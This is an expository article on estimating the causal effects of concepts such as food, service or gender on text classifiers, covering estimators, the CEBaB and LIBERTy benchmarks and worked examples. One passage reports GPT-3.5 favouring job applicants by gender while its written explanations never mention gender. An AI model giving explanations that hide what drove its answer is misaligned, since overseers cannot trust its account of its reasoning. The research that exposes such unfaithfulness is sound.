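# Estimating the causal effects of concepts on text classifiers when some concepts are unobserved

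## Concepts, text classifiers and causal effects

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of writing and returns a label or a score. A restaurant-booking site might use one to predict a rating between one and five stars from each customer's review. Such classifiers are now usually neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why a particular review was given two stars. An outsider can still explain the classifier's behaviour in terms a diner would use, such as the quality of the food or the manners of the waiter. That requires working out, for example, how much the review's opinion of the food changes the predicted rating.

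Estimating the causal effect of a concept on a text classifier requires finding out what the classifier would have returned if the concept had been different, for example if the same review had praised the food instead of criticising it. Researchers have taken their definitions and methods for this from causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of drugs, policies and other treatments, often from non-experimental data. Most methods that work from ordinary texts need a label for every concept that affects the output. Real data sets seldom have them all, and an unlabelled concept can distort the estimated effect of a labelled one.

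### Concepts and the causal graph

Researchers call these attributes concepts. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) describe a concept as a unit at a higher level than single words, such as the topic, sentiment or formality of a text. They give the example of a news article about a politician. If the politician's name were deleted, a classifier could probably still work out whom the article is about. Because a concept is spread over a text, changing it takes more than swapping a word. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a concept as an attribute whose meaning a person defines. Someone therefore has to draw up the list of concepts, and Feder and colleagues concede that it is not always clear which ones belong on it.

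The standard concepts for restaurant reviews are food, service, ambiance and noise. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers label each concept in a review as positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the review expresses no view on it. In their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, noise is unknown, and the overall rating is four stars.

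To state precisely how a concept affects an output, researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph for reviews is a chain:

state of the world (U) → concepts → text (X) → classifier's output N(X)

U stands for the whole situation behind the review, including the diner, the restaurant and the evening. The situation determines what the diner thinks of the food and the service, those opinions shape the text, and the text determines the output, so the concepts affect the output only through the text. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) developed this scheme for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* and pointed out that only the last arrow is known exactly. Anyone who can run the classifier N can get its output for any input, but nobody has a formula for the earlier arrows, which for reviews represent the process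 by which a diner's experience becomes text.

Other versions of the graph add detail. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, include a second background variable, V, for style, syntax and length, which affects the wording but none of the four concepts. They also give the real star rating a separate node from the classifier's prediction. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, divide the concepts into labeled and unlabeled ones.

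### Interventions, counterfactuals and confounders

An intervention sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value and cuts the arrows leading into it. The intervention that makes the food positive, regardless of how the evening went, is usually written do(food = positive). This differs from selecting reviews that praise the food, because those reviews come disproportionately from good restaurants, where the waiters also tend to be polite. The intervention changes the food and leaves the restaurant as it was. For images, Goyal and colleagues compare the do-notation to editing the cars out of street photographs to learn whether a bicycle detector depends on them.

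The counterfactual text is the review that the same diner would have written about the same evening had one concept been different. For the lobster review with the food made negative, it might read "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." The diner wrote only one review, so nobody observes the other. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that it persists even though a neural network is fully open to inspection. In practice, the counterfactual text is always either an approximation, such as a rewrite by a person or a language model, or a product of simulation. Bjøru and colleagues warn about a second meaning of the word. In much of explainable AI, a "counterfactual explanation" is a similar input that receives a different prediction, and it need not involve a causal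 graph.

The treated concept is the one whose effect a researcher wants to estimate. If it is food, then service is a confounder, because it affects the output and is correlated with food across reviews, although food does not cause it. In the graph, this connection runs backwards from food to the state of the world, then forwards through service to the text and the output. A mediator lies on a causal path from the treated concept to the output. The CEBaB graph has no arrows between its four concepts, but one could argue for an arrow from noise to ambiance, since a loud room is less pleasant. Ambiance would then mediate part of the effect of noise.

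Judea Pearl's back-door criterion gives a rule for choosing which concepts to hold constant when comparing reviews. A set of variables is sufficient if it contains nothing that the treated concept causes and blocks every path between the concept and the output that begins with an arrow into the concept. Gat and colleagues apply the rule to service and choose food, ambiance and noise. The real star rating has to stay out of the set because service is one of its causes. Holding it constant would also create a link between bad food and good service, because reviews with four real stars that complain about the food must have had something else to praise. The text has to stay out too, because the output cannot change when the text is fixed.

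The rule assumes that all the confounders are labelled. Gao and Chen observe that if one is not, a path through the state of the world and the unlabelled concept can stay open even when the researcher holds every labelled concept constant.

### The individual and the average effect

Let x be a review written in situation u, when concept C had the value c. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of changing C to c′, as Abraham and colleagues define it, is

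ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ N(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − N(x)

The first term is the average output (E stands for expected value) over the reviews that the same situation would have produced with C set to c′. An average is needed because one evening could lead to several differently worded reviews. The second term is the output for the review the diner wrote. With a single approximate counterfactual text x′, the estimate reduces to N(x′) − N(x). If a classifier returned four stars for the lobster review and two for the version with the terrible lobster, the estimated ICaCE of turning the food from positive to negative would be −2.

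Authors differ on how much of the background the definition should hold fixed. Gat and colleagues say that an individual effect should by definition control for writing style as well as the diner's situation. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) can do this because its texts are synthetic. A language model writes each text from a list of concept values, a persona and a template, with all randomness switched off. The counterfactual keeps the same persona and template, so there is only one for a given change in concept values, and the formula no longer needs an average.

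The causal concept effect (CaCE) answers the same question for a population of texts:

CaCE(c → c′) = E[ N(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ N(X) | do(C = c) ]

Medical statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect. In practice, researchers estimate it by averaging individual effects over many pairs of texts. Reversing the change in the concept reverses the sign of the effect. A CaCE of zero is compatible with large individual effects that cancel out. Abraham and colleagues base their evaluation on the ICaCE because they think users mostly want to know why a model gave a particular output for a particular input.

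Many classifiers return a probability for each possible rating. The effect is then a list of changes in probability, one per rating, which must add up to zero. To express effects in stars, Abraham and colleagues took the rating to which the classifier gave the highest probability.

### Total and direct effects

The effect of a concept is ambiguous when there is a mediator. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to an online doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a muted sense of taste. A classifier estimates the likelihood of various diseases from the message. A severe cough can make the throat sore, so the total effect of a milder cough includes any resulting relief to the throat. The direct effect includes only the change in the cough, with the throat as sore as before.

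Gat and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to rewrite the message both ways. When told to keep the throat fixed, it changed only the sentences about the cough. When told that a cough could affect the throat, it made the throat better in one rewrite and left it much the same in another. Both rewrites are reasonable, because a milder cough does not always mean a better throat. But an estimate of the total effect is right only if these two kinds of rewrite occur about as often as the two outcomes do in patients, and Gat and colleagues leave that problem open.

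The choice between direct and total effects matters most when the treated concept is sensitive. One of Toker and colleagues' data sets simulates the screening of job applications. In its causal graph, gender affects an applicant's true quality label only through education and work experience, so gender's direct effect on the label is zero but its total effect is not. Their counterfactuals pass a change on to everything downstream of it, so they measure total effects. Gao and Chen describe the effect as the result of changing one concept while all the others stay constant, which is the direct effect.

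For CEBaB the two are nearly the same, because none of its concepts causes another. However, Gat and colleagues leave open whether the real rating follows from the text or shapes it. If a diner decides on a rating before writing, that rating may lead them to add a line such as "we will be back", so the food also affects the text through the rating. A more basic limitation is that Goyal and colleagues assume one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which they note fails when concepts are mutually exclusive.

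### Quantities that resemble the effect

The easiest number to compute is the difference between the average output for reviews that praise the food and the average for reviews that criticise it. This difference mixes the effect of food with the effects of everything that accompanies good food. Feder and colleagues describe this problem in news articles. If a sentiment classifier's output correlates with the mention of a certain politician, the correlation alone does not establish whether the name affects the output, which would suggest political bias, or whether the adjectives that journalists use about that politician do, which would not.

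Goyal and colleagues built a test with a known answer. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a data set where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's prediction, so the CaCE of colour was zero. Yet with equal numbers of both kinds of bar, a perfect classifier labels 90% of the green images and 10% of the red ones "vertical", a gap of 80 percentage points that colour did not cause. More elaborate methods can also be confounded. TCAV, which measures how the output responds to movement along a concept's direction inside the network, gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum.

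Finding a concept inside a model also does not show that the concept affects the model's output. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict a concept from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about the concept. But Gat and colleagues stress that a model can encode many features without using them all in its decisions. For example, a review classifier's internal numbers might well encode a review's length even if its output is the same for long and short reviews with the same opinions. Probes therefore cannot reliably give causal explanations, as Abraham and colleagues also note, citing earlier work with simple analytic examples.

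A third quantity is the effect of the concept on the real rating. Abraham and colleagues measured both this and the effect on a classifier, a version of the language model BERT they trained to predict the stars. They used pairs of reviews that a person had edited to differ in one concept. The figures below are average changes in stars.

| Concept | Negative to positive: classifier | Negative to positive: human ratings | Negative to unknown: classifier | Negative to unknown: human ratings |
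|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

When concepts change from negative to positive, their effects on the classifier and on human raters rank in the same order, and Abraham and colleagues judge the two sets of numbers to be well aligned. The match is close for food, but service moves the classifier by 1.42 stars and human raters by 0.98, a difference of about 45%. The classifier can also respond less than people do: removing a complaint about the food raises its rating by only 1.00 star, compared with 1.37 for human raters. The comparison is rough, because the human figures pool all parts of the data set, including the training reviews. Still, an explanation of this classifier ought to report 1.42 for service, since 0.98 is the effect on human ratings.

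A model's sensitivity to a concept can differ widely from the concept's true effect on the outcome. Using simulated interviews with nurses, where the task is to predict workplace violence, Toker and colleagues compared models' sensitivity to a change in the nurse's gender with the true effect of that change. They measured sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in a model's predicted probabilities, and estimated the true effect by repeated random simulation from the equations that generate the data. The true effect was 1.27. A small language model that they had trained on the data had a sensitivity of 1.31, while GPT-4o, which they had not trained on it, had a sensitivity of 0.59. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's developers had deliberately reduced its sensitivity to demographic attributes.

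In their medical data set, the disease causes the symptoms, so removing a patient's headache does not change the disease, but it does change the text and therefore the classifier's diagnosis. Bjøru and colleagues explain more generally that the input always causes the prediction but is rarely a cause of the real attribute being predicted.

### An example with two concepts

An invented case with known effects will serve to check the estimators. Suppose that reviews express only two concepts, food (F) and service (S). Each takes the value +1 when the review is positive about it and −1 when it is negative, and both values are equally common. Neither concept causes the other, but good restaurants tend to be good at both, so F and S agree in three reviews out of four. That gives them a correlation of 0.5. The classifier returns the score

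N = 2F + S

If F switches from −1 to +1 in a review that criticises the food, and the service is unchanged, the term 2F rises from −2 to +2. The score therefore rises by 4, whatever the value of S. The ICaCE is 4 for every such review, and so is the CaCE. Since there is no mediator, the total and direct effects are the same. An estimator that has only the labels and the scores is correct if it returns 4.

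## Estimating a concept's effect when every concept is labelled

For the invented classifier N = 2F + S, an estimator should return 4 as the effect of changing the food from negative to positive. Several families of methods estimate such effects from data in which every relevant concept is labelled. They differ in what they substitute for the review the diner never wrote: an average of other reviews, a regression's prediction, another diner's review, an altered encoding, the output of a model trained to imitate the classifier, or a rewritten text.

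### Comparing average outputs

The simplest estimator sorts the texts by their label for the treated concept and subtracts one average output from the other. Goyal and colleagues called it ConExp, for "conditional expectation", and Abraham and colleagues write it CONEXP:

CONEXP(c → c′) = average N(x) over texts with C = c′ − average N(x) over texts with C = c

This is the CaCE formula without the do-operator. It requires only the classifier's outputs and the treated concept's labels. It gives the same estimate for every text and does not hold other concepts fixed.

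In the invented example, three-quarters of the reviews that praise the food also have good service and score 3. The rest score 1, so the average is 2.5. Reviews that criticise the food average −2.5. CONEXP returns the difference, 5. It would return 4 if food and service were uncorrelated, and the extra 1 comes from the better service that accompanies good food.

Even a mild correlation can distort ConExp's estimate. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, Goyal and colleagues found that ConExp put the effect of colour at 0.21 for a network that ignored colour. They found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities, where 60% of the women and 40% of the men had blonde hair. For a classifier that told women from men, ConExp put the effect of blonde hair at 0.152. Changing the hair colour with an image generator gave 0.049, which is also an approximation.

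### Regressing the output on the labels

The S-Learner holds the other concepts fixed by means of a regression. Statisticians use it to estimate how the effect of a treatment varies from person to person, and the S stands for "single", because one model covers treated and untreated cases. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to text classifiers as follows:

1. Run the classifier on each training text and record the output.
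2. Replace each text by its list of concept labels. The lobster review becomes "food positive, ambiance positive, service negative, noise unknown".
3. Fit a logistic regression R that predicts the recorded output from the labels.
4. For a new text, compute R twice, with the treated label switched and with the original label, and subtract.

S-Learner(x, c → c′) = R(labels of x with C = c′) − R(labels of x with C = c)

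The estimate is the prediction after the switch minus the prediction before it. The second term is the regression's own prediction and not the classifier's actual output N(x). Suppose that the classifier gives a review 4.3 stars, that R predicts 4.0 from the labels, and that R predicts 2.1 once the food label is negative. The S-Learner reports 2.1 − 4.0 = −1.9. Subtracting 4.3 instead would give −2.2 and would blame the food for a gap of 0.3 stars that has some other source in the text. (MCCE, the method of Gao and Chen, uses an altered form of this formula.)

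In the invented example, a linear regression on both labels recovers the weights 2 and 1 exactly, so the S-Learner returns 4. The regression can separate the two concepts only because the food and service labels differ in a quarter of the reviews. If they always matched, 3F, 3S and 2F + S would fit the scores equally well. Statisticians call this requirement overlap, meaning that texts alike in all other respects have to occur with different values of the treated concept.

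The estimate also depends on the form of the regression. A plain logistic regression gives each label one weight, whatever the other labels are. If the waiter's manners had no effect on a classifier's output when the food was terrible, R would not capture that.

The S-Learner also needs all the concept labels for each new text, and a user who wants an explanation seldom has them. Abraham and colleagues predicted them with language models fine-tuned to read a review followed by the name of a concept and return positive, negative or unknown. On unseen reviews, the version built on BERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.87, a score that counts each label equally and has a maximum of 1. So a few of the labels that go into the regression are wrong, even in a data set with labels for every concept.

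### Borrowing a real review

Abraham and colleagues' baseline, which they called Approx, uses no regression. To estimate what would happen if a review's service became positive, it looks for a different real review that has positive service and the same labels as the original on food, ambiance and noise. If several qualify, it picks one at random. With x_m as the borrowed review, the estimate is

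Approx(x, c → c′) = N(x_m) − N(x)

Gat and colleagues illustrate this with the lobster review. A valid match for the version with good service is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." It has the right four labels, but it describes a different meal at a different restaurant in different words.

This does no harm in the invented example, where a review that criticises the food and praises the service scores −1 and every match for it scores 3, so the difference is always 4. A real classifier also responds to things the labels leave out, so a single match gives a noisy estimate. Gat and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over several matches, which lowered the error of every method they tried it on. Averaging removes only differences unrelated to the treated concept.

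Matching makes no assumption about how the concepts combine, but it requires a match to exist. Four concepts with three values each allow 81 combinations of labels, and some are rare. Gat and colleagues drew their matches from about 730 reviews. They note that there may be no valid match, in which case Approx gives no estimate.

In their comparison of the methods, Abraham and colleagues credited only CausaLM and the S-Learner with controlling for confounding concepts. Approx arguably controls for them too, since choosing a review with the same service label holds service fixed, just as including service in a regression does.

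### Removing the concept from the encoding

A language model converts a text into an encoding (a vector of numbers), and the classifier's last layers turn the encoding into an output. Some methods change the encoding instead of the text. They need access to the inside of the classifier, so they do not work on a black box.

Feder and colleagues chose this route for CausaLM because, when they wrote, language models could rarely produce a realistic text that differed in one concept only. They take the language model inside the classifier, BERT, and continue its original training, in which it guesses hidden words and judges whether one sentence follows another. They add two tasks. A small classifier tries to predict the treated concept from the encoding, and the training changes BERT so that this classifier fails. Another small classifier predicts a control concept, a possible confounder, and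 the training changes BERT so that it succeeds. The quantity to minimise is

loss = loss(original tasks) + loss(control concept) − λ × loss(treated concept)

The minus sign means that training pushes BERT to forget the treated concept, and λ sets how strongly. In an example with news articles, the treated task is to tell whether a hidden word is an adjective, and the control task could be to predict the political orientation of the politician in the article. Without a control task, training BERT to forget one concept would also damage its information about correlated concepts, because they help predict the one being forgotten.

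The last step is to train a new output layer N′ on the altered encoding h′(x) and compare:

CausaLM(x) = N′(h′(x)) − N(x)

An encoding with no trace of the food corresponds to a review that does not mention the food. CausaLM can therefore estimate the effect of changing the opinion of the food from positive or negative to unknown, but not from negative to positive. Feder and colleagues note that their method measures the effect of a concept being present, whereas the CaCE measures the effect of changing its value.

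Because N′ is a new layer, it can also make up for the missing concept. Suppose a review that omits the food has F = 0, so removing praise for the food should lower the score by 2. Suppose too that the forgetting works perfectly, leaving S but not F in the new encoding. If N′ is trained to reproduce the old scores from S alone, it learns 2S, because good service usually comes with good food. For a review that praises both, the score falls from 3 to 2, a drop of 1 instead of 2. The average drop over all reviews that praise the food is 1.5. CausaLM can therefore understate an effect even when the control task works as intended.

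Concept erasure deletes concept information from the encodings directly. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the encodings, removes the component of every encoding that this classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than chance. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds and found that accuracy in predicting the concept fell to chance after four or five. As with CausaLM, the estimate applies only to removing a concept. Feder and colleagues found that INLP tends to overestimate effects because it has no control task.

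In the invented example, if the encoding consists of the two numbers F and S, the first round deletes F. Service still predicts food correctly in three reviews out of four, which beats chance, so the second round deletes S as well. Every review now scores 0. Among reviews that praise the food, the average score falls from 2.5 to 0, whereas removing food alone would have lowered it by 2. Deleting both therefore overstates the effect by a quarter, as CONEXP does.

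Lemberger and Saillenfest, in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, extend erasure from removing a concept to changing its value. They split each encoding into a small part, x∥, which contains everything that a linear classifier could use to predict the concept, and the remainder, x⊥. They keep the remainder and replace the small part with the one that a text with the desired value z would be expected to have:

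new x∥ = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

A regression on the texts labelled z gives W(z) and b(z). The classifier then processes the new encoding, and the change in its output is the estimated effect. The method takes little compute and needs labels only for the treated concept.

Its weakness is that its causal graph contains only one concept, so it doesn't treat service as a separate cause to hold fixed. In the invented example, the method raises S by 1 whenever it turns the food from negative to positive, and it returns 5. In general, if the classifier is linear in the encoding, the method's average over a balanced set of texts equals the CONEXP estimate, because the new encodings have the same mean as those of real texts with the value z. On real reviews, Lemberger and Saillenfest's estimate for turning service from negative to positive was 2.02 stars, against 1.36 with human-edited reviews. They also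 overestimated the effects of food and ambiance but underestimated the effect of noise.

### Training a copy of the classifier

A causal proxy model (CPM) learns to predict what the classifier would return for the counterfactual text. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, the training starts from a copy P of the classifier with the same architecture and weights, so in practice it too requires access to the model. The copy then learns from pairs, each made up of a review x and an approximate counterfactual x′ in which one concept is different. It has two objectives:

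- P(x) should match N(x).
- P(x, with a signal that concept C changes to c′) should match N(x′).

In the simpler version, the signal is an extra token at the end of the review, with a separate token for each possible change, such as "service becomes positive". The copy never sees x′ itself. It has to work out from x and the token how the classifier would respond to x′. Once training is over, the estimate for a new review needs no counterfactual text:

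CPM(x, c → c′) = P(x; token for C = c′) − N(x)

Unlike the S-Learner, the CPM subtracts the classifier's actual output. It also takes the whole review as input, not just a list of labels, so its estimates can reflect the wording.

The other version signals the change through the copy's internal numbers. In BERT, it reserves a block of 192 numbers in the tenth layer for each concept. To make the service in review x positive, one runs the copy on any other review with positive service and inserts the service block from that run into the run on x. The copy gets no other information about the change, so training forces it to store its information about service in that block.

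The pairs can come from human editing or from sampling, which rest on different assumptions. The CEBaB training data yielded 19,684 edited pairs, in which a crowdworker had changed one concept and tried to keep everything else the same. For the sampled pairs, the researchers took 1,755 reviews, each based on a different original, and drew 74,574 pairs that agree on every label but one. Some pairs repeat the same review, which trains the copy to predict no effect where nothing has changed.

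Sampling needs only factual texts, so it is the easier option when the data contain the labels. But a sampled partner is an Approx match, used in training instead of at the time of explanation, and it is similar to the original only on the labelled concepts. Suppose price is unlabelled and restaurants with good food charge more. An editor who rewrites a review to improve the food leaves the remark about the bill unchanged, but a sampled partner with good food is more likely to complain about the bill, so the copy learns to predict the lower rating that results from the complaint. More pairs would not help, because the copy would only learn the wrong average more precisely.

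### Having a language model rewrite the text

Language models can now write counterfactual edits in place of crowdworkers. The CPM paper tested this with GPT-3, using examples of the desired change in the prompt. The instruction was "Make the following restaurant reviews include POSITIVE mentions of SERVICE." It did not name the concepts that should stay the same, so GPT-3 had to infer them from the examples. Six human-edited pairs showed the pattern clearly, but four sampled pairs showed it less well. In one sampled pair, the original calls the food "decent but not great" and the supposed counterfactual praises "wonderful food". Given the sampled pairs, GPT-3 reduced a complaint about an average meal and a disappointing visit to "The service was amazing and the food was alright."

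Gat and colleagues put the causal assumptions in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to change the treated concept from t to t′ and to leave alone the concepts that the back-door criterion selects. For a total effect, it can also list the mediators as concepts that may change, as in the example of the cough. For a direct effect, it lists them among the concepts to hold fixed. The estimate is then the difference in the classifier's outputs,

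N(rewritten text) − N(x)

or the average of this difference over several rewrites.

The rewrites do not depend on the classifier, so one batch can be used to explain any number of classifiers, whereas a CPM explains only the one it was trained to copy. However, each new text needs its own rewrite, and Gat and colleagues found that choosing matches from a fixed set of texts could be up to 1,000 times faster.

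To write a prompt, researchers need the names of the concepts to hold fixed, but not a label for each text. The model may still change concepts that the prompt does not name, depending on how heavily it edits. When asked to make a review more positive about the food, a model that edits lightly will probably leave a complaint about parking unchanged, while another might also add a cheerful last line. Researchers can check for such changes only in concepts they can measure. When Gat and colleagues generated rewrites to train a matching model, they discarded those in which their concept predictors detected a change in another labelled concept. This filter would not detect a change in an unlabelled concept such as parking.

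Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, apply the same idea to questions that people put to large language models. An auxiliary model reads a question, lists its concepts, identifies the current value of each and proposes alternatives. It then edits the question so that one concept takes a new value, or so that a reader can no longer tell its value, and keeps the rest the same. The researchers put the original and edited questions to the model under study many times and compare the distributions of its answers:

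effect of C = average over alternative values c′ of D_KL( answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is never negative, so it measures the size of an effect but not its direction.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, in 70% of trials, up from 26%. This gives a divergence of about 0.42. The model never mentioned gender in its written explanations, and the method is meant to expose such omissions.

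Repeated questioning is expensive, and small samples give unreliable distributions. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to the whole data set, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. They also assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. Age and gender nearly meet this condition, but age and work experience do not, because a 22-year-old applicant could not realistically have thirty years of nursing experience.

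### What the methods assume about the other concepts

The table lists what each method requires for the treated concept and what it assumes about labels for the rest.

| Method | Treated concept | Labels for the other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CONEXP | A label for each text | Uses none; correct only if the other influences on the output are unrelated to the treated concept |
| S-Learner | A label for each text | Needs a label for every confounding concept, in the training texts and, at least as a prediction, in the text to explain |
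| Approx | A label for each text | Needs the same labels as the S-Learner, plus a real text with the right combination |
| CausaLM | A label for each training text | Needs labels for each concept that the control task is to preserve; Abraham and colleagues preserved only the most strongly correlated one |
| INLP; Lemberger and Saillenfest's method | A label for each training text | Uses none; correlated concepts change along with the treated one |
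| CPM, human-edited pairs | A label for each edit | Needs none, if the editors left everything else alone |
| CPM, sampled pairs | A label for each training text | Needs a label for every confounding concept in the training texts, but none in the text to explain |
| Language-model rewrites (Gat and colleagues) | Its name and its desired value | Needs the names of the concepts to hold fixed, but no labels; relies on the model to leave unnamed concepts alone |
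| Edited questions (Matton and colleagues) | The auxiliary model supplies its name and values | Needs no human labels; relies on the auxiliary model to change one concept at a time |

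## Testing the estimates against edited and simulated texts

We can check an estimate for N = 2F + S against the correct answer, 4, which follows from the formula. We can't read the correct effect off a neural network in this way. If the S-Learner puts the effect of the food at 1.9 stars and label matching puts it at 1.4, we need a reference effect to tell which is closer. A reference effect is a value for the same change that comes from a source other than the methods being compared. Abraham and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly measured how well explanation methods agreed with one another, and that the few with a known answer used simplified artificial data.

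Two benchmarks provide reference effects for text classifiers by pairing each text with a counterfactual version. CEBaB (2022) pairs real restaurant reviews with versions edited by people. LIBERTy (January 2026) uses a simulation to produce both versions.

### How people edited the reviews in CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote reviews to meet assigned goals, such as making the opinion of the food negative or hiding it, while keeping everything else the same. Each of the four concepts can change to either of its two other values, so a review has eight possible goals. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts.

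Five workers then labelled each text for each concept, and five rated it from one to five stars. A label counted if at least three of the five agreed on it. The majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases, and 88% of the texts received a majority star rating. Two versions of a review whose labels differ on a single concept form an edit pair. The reference effect is the classifier's output for one version minus its output for the other.

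A method trained on two versions of the same review could learn a concept's effect by comparing them, which is impossible with ordinary reviews. Abraham and colleagues therefore kept all versions of a review on the same side of the split between training and test data. They also trained their classifiers on a set of 1,755 texts that included only one version of each review. None of the explanation methods they compared learned from edited pairs.

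### Measuring the distance between two effects

The ICaCE-Error is the average distance between a method's estimates and the reference effects. If M(x, c → c′) is the method's estimate for review x, and x′ is the edited version, then

ICaCE-Error = average over edit pairs of Dist( N(x′) − N(x), M(x, c → c′) )

Both arguments are lists of changes in probability, one for each rating. Abraham and colleagues used three versions of Dist. With r as the reference effect, e as the estimate, and ‖·‖ as the length of a vector, they are:

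- L2 distance: ‖r − e‖
- cosine distance: 1 − (r · e) / (‖r‖ ‖e‖)
- norm difference: | ‖r‖ − ‖e‖ |

Suppose that a classifier has three ratings, low, middle and high. It gives the original review the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). After an editor changes the review's opinion of the food from positive to negative, it gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The reference effect is the second set of probabilities minus the first, (0.6, 0, −0.6). An explanation method estimates (0.3, 0.1, −0.4), which gets the general direction right but underestimates the size of the effect.

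The entries differ by 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, so the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.37. The reference vector has length √0.72 = 0.85 and the estimate has length √0.26 = 0.51, so the norm difference is 0.34. The dot product r · e is 0.18 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.42. Dividing it by the two lengths gives 0.97, so the cosine distance is only 0.03.

The cosine distance ignores the size of an effect and the norm difference ignores its direction, so only the L2 distance reflects both kinds of error. For example, an estimate of (−0.6, 0, 0.6), which reverses the direction of the food's effect on the rating, would have a norm difference of zero, a cosine distance of 2 (the maximum), and an L2 distance of 1.70.

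### Results on the edited reviews

The table gives the errors for BERT, trained to predict one of five ratings. The figures for the causal proxy models (CPMs) come from *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* and are for the version that marks a change with an extra token. The other figures come from Abraham and colleagues. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a classifier's accuracy among the concepts. The random baseline subtracts one random list of probabilities from another.

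| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching (Approx) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random baseline | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CPM trained on sampled texts | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
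| CPM trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Abraham and colleagues concluded that label matching, their simple baseline, was the best of the methods they compared, which is fair for the study as a whole but not for every column. For this classifier, matching has the smallest norm difference and the smallest average over the three distances, but the S-Learner has a clearly lower L2 error and INLP a marginally lower cosine distance. Matching did much better when BERT only had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with an L2 error of 0.19, against 0.31 for the S-Learner and 0.51 for CONEXP.

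The test put CausaLM and INLP at a disadvantage because they estimate only the effect of removing a concept, while the edit pairs also include changes from negative to positive. Part of their error comes from this mismatch.

TCAV's three figures are about what a method would get if it always estimated an effect near zero. If TCAV's estimates are in fact near zero, the reference effects have an average length of roughly 0.8, and the S-Learner's L2 error of 0.74 is only slightly better than predicting no change.

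The CPMs had much lower L2 errors than the S-Learner, at 0.63 when trained on sampled texts and 0.45 when trained on human edits. The extra data alone does not account for the gain. When the researchers added the human edits to the S-Learner's training data, its error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The S-Learner reduces every text to four labels, so it cannot use the fact that two texts are versions of the same review. A CPM learns directly from such pairs. However, the CPM with the lowest error learned from the same kind of edits that supply the reference effects, and some workers wrote edits for both the training and the test data. Abraham and colleagues found that a model could not identify who wrote the edits much better than chance, which makes it unlikely that personal style explains much of the gain.

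Language-model rewrites also did well. Gat and colleagues explained five classifiers, including two versions of Llama 2, and averaged the three distances over all 24 possible changes of concept. ChatGPT, with three examples in its prompt, had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for label matching. A randomly chosen review with the desired value of the treated concept had an error of 0.66, so matching on the other labels removed only about an eighth of the error. Averaging over ten rewrites lowered ChatGPT's error to 0.28, and averaging over ten matches lowered the matching error to 0.49. On this evidence, there was little reason to use labels when a capable language model was available.

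### Simulating both versions of a text

Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy because they doubted that human edits are a sound reference. They wrote the causes of each text as a set of equations, which determine exactly what follows from changing one concept. They did this for three tasks: predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses, diagnosing a disease from a patient's post on a medical forum, and rating job applicants from their personal statements. Each causal graph has eight or nine concepts, including the one the classifier predicts.

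In the medical data, the disease is migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and each symptom is absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). The equation for headache is

headache = 0.7 × [migraine] + 0.4 × [sinusitis] + 0.3 × light sensitivity + 0.3 × nasal congestion + noise

The terms in square brackets equal 1 if the patient has that disease and 0 otherwise, and the simulation rounds the total to 0, 1 or 2. For example, a patient with migraine, strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a noise term of 0.3 has a total of 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, a strong headache. GPT-4o then writes the post from the list of symptoms, a persona and a template.

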